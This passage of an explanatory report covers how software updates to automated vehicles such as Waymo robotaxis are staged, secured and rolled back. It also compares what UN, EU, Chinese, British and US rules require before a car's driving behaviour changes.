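Even these figures are optimistic, because a company tracks many kinds of event. If it tests 100 of them at the 5 per cent level and none of their rates has changed, it can expect up to five false alarms. Testing at the 0.1 per cent level would make false alarms rare, but the company would raise an alarm only after 22 events of one kind in ten million miles, and its chance of detecting a doubled rate would fall from 84 to 36 per cent.

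Small groups are much better at detecting changes in common events. If hard braking occurs once per 1,000 miles and the update doubles it, forty cars have about an 87 per cent chance of revealing the increase in two days. But changes in common events can be a poor guide to changes in rare ones. A car that rolls gently past a school bus doesn't brake hard, so a count of hard braking would miss the fault. At the rate of the citations that Waymo linked to that fault, forty cars would have received about one citation every 200 days.

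The results of the first stage also depend on which cars get the update and when. Engineers will learn little from cars in Phoenix about how the update handles the hills of San Francisco, and a group that starts in July will meet few school buses.

The main benefit of a small first group is that it limits harm from undetected faults. If a fault injures someone once per million miles, forty cars have about a 4 per cent chance of causing an injury in a week, whereas the whole fleet would cause about four injuries in the same time.

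### Two releases in one fleet

While release 42 is being rolled out, most cars still run release 41, which makes the two easier to compare. If the company randomly chooses which cars in each city get release 42 first, both groups drive in much the same weather and traffic, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the software. But the count for release 41 also varies by chance. With ten million miles in each group, the company has only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a doubled rate, compared with 84 per cent if it already knew the old rate exactly.

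Incidents are also harder to interpret when vehicles are running different versions at the same time. When NHTSA questioned Waymo about school buses in December 2025, it asked which vehicles had received each change, whether Waymo had withdrawn the unmodified version, and whether a changed component was interchangeable with earlier versions.

A robotaxi company owns its cars and can update them all to the same release within weeks. Owners of private cars can postpone or decline updates, and each choice multiplies the number of possible version combinations. Bombarda and colleagues' two controllers, with three and four versions, gave 12 combinations. If owners could accept or decline each of ten independent updates, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A company can avoid most of these by requiring owners to install updates in order, but it still has to support cars that have fallen behind.

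The same software release may behave differently in a vehicle with other brakes or sensors. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission for approval to carry passengers in a new vehicle, the Ojai, alongside its Jaguars. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo may add reviews for a substantial change of this kind.

### Getting the software into the car

A car with enough storage can keep two copies of its software in separate areas, called partitions. For example, it runs release 41 from the first partition while it downloads release 42 to the second. Once parked, it checks and installs the new copy, then restarts from the second partition. If release 42 fails to start, the car goes back to release 41, which is still intact. This start-up check can't detect software that runs but drives badly.

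Many of a car's smaller controllers, such as those for the brakes or the battery, store only one copy of their software. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional update erases the controller's flash memory and then writes the new program. If the power fails halfway through, the controller may no longer work. A second memory partition reduces this risk but can make the hardware considerably more expensive. An update may also involve several controllers, which must all switch to compatible versions. The fault in the Jeep hybrids arose from incomplete communication between two controllers.

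Liu and colleagues built a system that patches a controller without stopping it. Engineers put placeholders in the original program. At each placeholder, the program checks whether a patch exists for that place and the current task. If so, it runs the patch, then either runs or skips the whole original section. Each patch must fit into time that the engineers have reserved, so that braking, for example, is never late. New patches go into empty memory and never overwrite old ones.

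On a test board, an active patch added less than four millionths of a second. The researchers designed the system to fit the strictest level of ISO 26262, the standard for hazards from electronic faults, but nobody has certified it for use in cars. It also suits small repairs to hand-written code better than changes to a driving network, because engineers can't confine the effect of new weights to one kind of traffic the way they can confine a patch to one task.

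Some changes don't need new software in the car. Waymo tells the regulator in its advice letter that it may adjust the operating parameters of some or all of its cars, including where, at what hours and in what weather they drive. A company can use such settings to stop a release from driving in certain places or conditions without removing the release. Waymo's nationwide pause on interstate driving, reported in The Daily Car News' *Waymo recalls robotaxis over software that struggles with police directions* (2026), had this effect.

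The same settings can also expand the area where the cars drive. Waymo says it completes a thorough validation before starting driverless service in a new area. But a car's release number stays the same when only its settings change, so a log that records only the release number won't show the change. NHTSA's request covers related systems "on or off the vehicle", which would include settings on a company's servers.

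### Signatures and downgrades

Anyone who could send false updates to a fleet could change how thousands of cars drive. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) points out that updates often involve several suppliers who stay in contact with the manufacturer, and each connection gives an attacker another possible way in. An attacker might also enter through a less protected part, such as the entertainment system, and then try to reach the controls.

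Companies usually protect a release with a digital signature, which is a code computed from the release and a secret key. The car checks the code with a matching public key. A valid signature proves who issued the release and that nobody has changed it since, but it is not evidence that the car will drive well with it.

Signatures alone don't prevent downgrades. Suppose release 40 had a security hole that release 41 closed. Release 40 still has a valid signature, so an attacker could install it and use the hole. To prevent this, the car can store the highest release number it has run and reject anything lower. But then the company can't go back to release 41 if release 42 drives badly.

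One solution is to give each release a second number, which rises only when the company closes a security hole. The cars might then have these rules:

| Release | Security number | Does a car on release 42 accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | No, because the car requires at least 8 |
| 41 | 8 | Yes, so the company can go back to it |
| 42 | 8 | Already installed |

Returning to release 41 fails if release 42 also fixes a security flaw, because release 42 then has security number 9 and the car rejects release 41. The company could issue release 43, which combines the old prediction network with the new security code. Cars would accept it, but nobody has driven with that combination before, so engineers have to test it while release 42 is still on the road. They can save time by preparing and testing release 43 before release 42 goes out.

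Going back to an earlier release also restores its faults. Cars returned to release 41 will again react late to cyclists who swing out around vans. If release 42 changed the format of stored maps or settings, release 41 may not be able to read them. Tesla was able to restore an earlier version on some cars after the false braking in 2021, but a company has to plan for a rollback before it needs one.

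### A quick fix or a tested one

Liu and colleagues say conventional updates to safety-critical controllers often need months of renewed validation. Waymo's school bus hotfix reached the first cars six days after the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send it. Waymo says it validated the hotfix, but the recall report doesn't specify whether the hotfix went through the full review that an ordinary release receives. The release also contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Each extra change makes a hurried release harder to test, and makes it harder to tell afterwards which change had which effect.

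Delay has a cost too. Suppose a known fault causes one dangerous event every five days, and engineers want ten more days to test the repair. Waiting costs two events. If the extra tests would reduce the chance of a new fault from 10 to 2 per cent, and a new fault would cause 15 events before the company withdrew it, the tests prevent on average

(0.10 − 0.02) × 15 = 1.2 events

so the company should send the repair now. But if it can avoid nine tenths of the known events by restricting where or when the cars drive, waiting costs only 0.2 events and the tests are worthwhile. The Austin school district's request to keep the cars off the road at school times would have bought time in this way. In practice, a company seldom knows these probabilities well, and it also loses revenue while its cars are parked, which gives it a reason to judge the repair ready.

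Releasing a repair in stages involves the same trade-off. A small first group limits the harm if the repair is faulty, but every other car keeps the known fault until it receives the repair. Waymo took 12 days to install the hotfix on all its cars, and the last of the 12 citations came on the ninth day after installation began.

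## What does the law require before a car's driving behaviour is changed?

Companies choose most of the checks in a staged release themselves. Whether they must tell anyone outside the company about a change depends on the country, and sometimes on the reason for it.

Suppose a company wants to change how its cars yield to buses. The cars often react late when a bus signals to leave its stop, so the bus driver has to wait. In the next release, a retrained network forecasts when the bus will move, so that the car gives way sooner. The engineers expect an improvement, but Waymo's August 2025 release, which also changed how the software forecast other road users' intentions, led cars to drive past stopped school buses. This section explains whom the company has to tell about the bus update, what it has to show them, and when.

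In Europe, Japan and many other places, a maker needs type approval before selling a vehicle. An authority examines the maker's documents and a representative vehicle, and its approval covers every vehicle of that type. In the United States, makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator steps in later if something is wrong. Updates are difficult for both systems to handle because they change vehicles already on the road.

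### Keeping a record of every update

The main international rule is *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the international agreements on vehicle rules. It applies to cars, trucks, trailers and tractors that permit software updates.

To get type approval, a maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the maker still follows the procedures, and can withdraw the certificate if it doesn't.

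For the bus update, the maker would have to identify which other systems depend on the one it is changing, and confirm that the update suits the hardware and software in each target vehicle. It would have to check whether the update affects any type-approved system, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. It would then have to record the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation.

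The search for dependent systems is the step most likely to have exposed the fault in Waymo's August release, where a new forecast triggered an older feature. However, the regulation doesn't specify how engineers should search or how well a car must drive. A maker could follow every procedure and still release an update that made its cars worse at yielding to buses.

The maker must notify the approval authority of any modification that affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the documents required for approval, but the authority doesn't have to see every update in advance. Once notified, the authority can accept that the type still complies, or ask for a new test report before it extends the approval. Other UN regulations cover particular systems and have their own approvals. For example, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance and has separate sections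 on software identification and on modifying an approved type.

The maker is the first to judge whether the bus update affects an approval. If it concludes that the update doesn't, it records its reasons and can go ahead. An inspector may examine those reasons later.

### What the identification number identifies

Regulation 156 also provides for a software identification number called an RXSWIN, in which the X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, steering software comes under Regulation 79, so its number begins with "RX79", according to the testing company UL Solutions. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port.

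Regulation 156 requires the maker to change the number when a modification leads to an extended or new approval, not with every release. If the maker decides that the bus update affects no approval, cars with the old and new releases can carry the same number but yield to buses differently. An investigator would then need the maker's register, which must list the software versions covered by each number before and after an update.

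The original regulation let makers choose whether to use these numbers. The 01 series of amendments later made them mandatory, according to the UN working group's terms of reference in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add the numbers to 13 other regulations, including those on braking and steering. The plan would also let makers get separate approvals for software on cars already registered and software on new cars, which may have different hardware. It was still under discussion in September 2026.

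Regulation 156's definition of a software update includes changes to configuration parameters. A package the company sends to its cars to change how long they wait for a bus therefore counts, even if the driving network stays the same. It is less clear whether a setting changed only on the company's servers would count.

### Installing safely and driving safely

The regulation is most specific about installation. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the update and to recover if it fails. After a failed or interrupted update, it must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing the update during driving may be unsafe, the maker must prevent anyone from driving the vehicle until installation ends, and stop the driver from using functions that would make the vehicle unsafe or disrupt the installation.

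These rules would help if the bus update stopped halfway, but not if it installed perfectly and the cars then drove past school buses, because that would not count as a failed update under the regulation.

The maker must also be able to tell the vehicle's user about the update beforehand, including its purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions. This suits a private owner who supervises driver assistance and has learned where it goes wrong. But UNECE defines "vehicle user" to include employees of the maker or of a fleet manager, so a robotaxi company could apparently comply by informing its own staff. The requirement does not cover bus drivers, who would have to deal with the change.

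The standard ISO 24089 adds more engineering detail, covering the company's organisation, the servers that deliver updates, the vehicles that receive them, the contents of each update package and the campaign that sends it to a chosen group of vehicles. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as the closest standard to Regulation 156. The UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) also refers to it, but that guidance isn't mandatory. A company can use the standard to show that it sent the right package to the right cars, but would need other evidence to show that those cars yield safely.

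### Approving the driving itself

A new UN regulation, No. 185, covers how automated driving systems drive, but it is not yet in force. It was described as adopted in several announcements in the summer of 2026, including Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), because the UN forum on vehicle rules voted for it on 24 June. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

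In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that Regulation 185 relies more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes sense for a system that can fail in situations no test includes. For the bus update, the main question would be whether the argument that the car is safe around buses still holds, since some of the evidence would come from the old release. The answer would depend heavily on how closely an authority read the argument.

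A parallel UN text, a global technical regulation, has the same technical content as Regulation 185 but suits countries with different legal systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a country can write the global regulation into national law and apply it through either self-certification or type approval. Under Regulation 185, by contrast, participating countries recognise one another's approvals. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by the motoring and motorsport federation FIA, welcomes both texts but calls them a beginning, not "definitive validation of this technology".

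The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets European Union approval rules for vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in a car park. The maker submits a safety concept and test results, and the authority audits the maker's safety management and makes spot checks. The rules list scenarios that the maker must consider. One is a vehicle entering the roadway, which is similar to a bus leaving its stop. The self-driving vehicle is expected to follow, slow down or stop. The maker must also create scenarios for other foreseeable dangers.

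Under the rules, one possible criterion for putting a system on the market is a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, 10 million hours is 250 million miles, so the limit is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to support that rate. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would take about four and a half years to reach that total. An authority therefore can't wait for road evidence before approving a system, let alone a new release of it.

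According to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, 1,500 is also the legal limit on yearly registrations for each type of fully automated vehicle, and the EU has chosen to lift it first for automated parking. The limit restricts how many cars can share an undiscovered fault. After approval, the maker remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life, and each EU country can still decide where the cars may operate.

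Britain is adding a separate authorisation scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves, and a named company will be responsible for how each one drives. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation and vary, suspend or withdraw it. It plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Whether the bus update will need permission will depend largely on those conditions and the detailed regulations.

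### Filing and approval in China

China has moved furthest towards checking updates in advance. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on market access, recalls and over-the-air updates. It took effect immediately, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Notice on Strengthening the Admission, Recall, and Software Over-the-Air Upgrade Management*. The trade publication Just Auto reports that a maker must submit technical details of its driver assistance and update functions when it applies to sell a vehicle.

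The rules involve both filing, where a company gives the authorities details of an update before releasing it, and approval, where it has to wait for permission. The ministry's later meeting with carmakers, reported by the market information service SMM, dealt with filing requirements, but AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* reports that updates related to autonomous driving need approval. The bus update would need at least a filing if it changed driver assistance, and apparently approval if it changed an automated driving system.

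One purpose of the rules is to stop companies from quietly repairing defects. The Chinese market regulator's draft rules of August 2025, described in Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*, would forbid companies to release an update without filing it first, send out software they haven't tested enough, or use updates to hide defects. The engineering firm APA Engineering says the February rules already treat any software patch that addresses a defect as a recall, and require the maker to stop producing and selling affected vehicles until it has fixed the problem. If that summary is right, a company that finds its cars passing school buses would have strong reasons both to repair them quickly and to avoid calling the behaviour a defect.

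China is introducing further rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists GB 44721-2026, a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027. The compiler used language models to prepare this list and warns that it is not authoritative. A mandatory standard for driver assistance will apply six months before GB 44721-2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

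China is also considering a test of whether automated cars obey traffic rules, which could include giving way to buses. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would require a car to pass this test when its maker applies for permission to produce or import it. A car could pass and then receive an update that changes how it applies those rules. A separate draft from October 2026, on validating automotive software functions, could partly close this gap.

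### In the United States, the reason for the change matters

The company doesn't need federal approval for the bus update or any other ordinary update. Federal safety standards don't specify how an automated car should yield to a bus. The company's main duty is to notify NHTSA and carry out a recall if it finds that its vehicles have a safety defect or violate a federal standard.

In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that a company is conducting a recall when it updates its software to correct a safety problem, but not when it makes an already reasonably safe system safer. Some people object to the word "recall" when the cars never go back to a workshop. Smith would distinguish "physical recalls" from "virtual recalls", because a virtual one causes owners little trouble and can reach nearly every car. He adds that an easy repair doesn't make the original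 danger less serious.

Over-the-air recalls have become common. Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, counts five in 2020 and 24 in 2024. Those 24 covered 6,769,773 vehicles, nearly a quarter of all vehicles recalled that year. The company must still notify owners by first-class mail, even if every car has already received the repair. The letters can help owners understand why their car behaves differently and watch for the change, although Smith calls them perhaps "a tad anachronistic".

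The legal duties therefore depend on why the company is changing the software. A company has to report a recall if it changes how its cars yield because they have been passing school buses, but not if it makes the same change to save bus drivers a few seconds. Waymo's August 2025 release created the danger, but the company had no duty to report that release as a recall because it was not repairing a known defect. Waymo did file a recall for the hotfix that was meant to remove the danger.

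It is also hard to tell a repair from an improvement. Suppose cars fail to yield once in 10,000 encounters with buses, and an update reduces this to once in 20,000. Whether the update is a recall depends on whether the old rate was an unreasonable risk, and the law sets no threshold for that. Raviv says NHTSA considers how important the faulty component is to safe operation, how often it failed and in what circumstances. He suggests makers may want to treat doubtful cases as recalls, since they can face investigations and penalties if NHTSA later disagrees.

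States can add requirements. In California, a company needs permits to operate driverless cars and to carry passengers in them, and the Department of Motor Vehicles used its permit powers to keep Waymo off freeways. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Both powers are most useful after something has gone wrong. Bills before Congress in 2026, including the SELF DRIVE Act, would require makers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case. This requirement would do little to control updates unless makers also had to revise the safety case for each release and show it to someone.

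The table compares the rules for a bus update that the company considers an improvement.

| Rules | Before the release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | The maker assesses and records the change, and notifies the authority if it affects an approval | Authorities can inspect the records |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | The authority has approved the system on the basis of documents, audits and tests | The maker reports on safety in service and remains responsible |
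| China, driver assistance | The maker files details of the update | The regulator can investigate defects and order recalls |
| China, automated driving | The maker apparently needs approval for the update | The same |
| United States, federal law | No approval or recall report | The maker must report a recall if it finds a safety defect |

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have a similar problem with software that learns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and a significant change can require another review. For example, the maker of a program that detects eye disease in photographs might have to wait for a new review each time it retrained the program for a new type of camera.

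In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a plan for AI software into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

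A plan for the bus update might allow the company to retrain the forecasting network on new recordings of buses, within the same cities and weather. Each release would have to pass a fixed set of closed-loop tests and go to 40 cars first, and the company would have to withdraw it if a car drove past a stopped school bus. An authority would review the plan once rather than review each release.

The idea works well for changes with predictable limits. A plan could allow a company to lengthen the gap its cars leave behind buses, but never to shorten it below two metres. Even then, the authority would need evidence that the longer gap doesn't cause problems elsewhere, such as cars blocking a junction.

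Retraining a driving network is harder to fit into a plan. The maker of an eye-disease program can compare its answer about a photograph with a specialist's, but a driving network has no such simple check. Retraining can also change more than the engineers intended. Even if a plan allowed changes only to how the network forecasts the movements of buses, the tests would have to cover everything the network does.

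A plan written around the forecasting network alone would probably have missed Waymo's August fault, but one that required tests of the whole car around school buses might have caught it. Those tests would need a strict pass mark. If the car had to handle 3,000 varied encounters without a failure, the zero-failure rule would support a failure rate no higher than 1 in 1,000, provided the tests resembled real encounters. At that rate, a fleet that met 500 stopped school buses a day could still drive past one every two days.

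Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each release to have up to 2 per cent more failures than the one before, to allow for chance in the tests. After 20 releases, the rate could have risen by

1.02²⁰ − 1 ≈ 49%

even though every release followed the plan. With a release every six weeks, this would take a little over two years. The company would therefore have to compare each release with the one that the authority originally reviewed, as well as with the latest. It would also need fresh tests from time to time, because engineers who keep adjusting a network until it passes the same 3,000 encounters may improve little except its score on those encounters.

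### Who should wait for permission?

One argument for requiring prior approval is that a software update also affects people outside the car who have no say in it, such as children crossing in front of a school bus. Without prior approval, the company decides for them whether to accept the risk, and it loses money while it delays the release. The American system depends on someone noticing an error afterwards, which took weeks in the school bus case.

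The strongest argument against prior approval is that it can keep dangerous software on the road while an authority reviews the fix. The citations that Waymo linked to the August fault came about once every four days. At that rate, the cars might have illegally passed about seven more buses during a 30-day review of the hotfix, not counting any that went unrecorded. Smith points out that, with wireless updates, companies must decide in seconds what once took weeks, such as whether to disable a feature at once or leave it on until a repair is ready.

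Prior approval might not have stopped the August release either. Waymo's own reviewers had let it through, and an authority that read the same test results would probably have approved it too, unless it ran different tests or asked about older features that used the new forecasts. Doing either takes engineers who understand the system, and a regulator would need enough of them to keep up with a release every few weeks from every company.

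But the delay matters much less for the bus update than for the hotfix. Bus drivers would lose a few seconds at each stop if the cars took another month to start yielding sooner, but a child could die if the cars kept passing school buses for that month. A law could require advance review only for changes that can wait, and let companies restrict their cars or send urgent repairs immediately if they notify the regulator at the same time.

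Companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary changes as urgent repairs, just as American law now gives them a reason to describe repairs as improvements. The regulator would need access to the company's incident records to check these descriptions, and the power to withdraw a release if its description was false.
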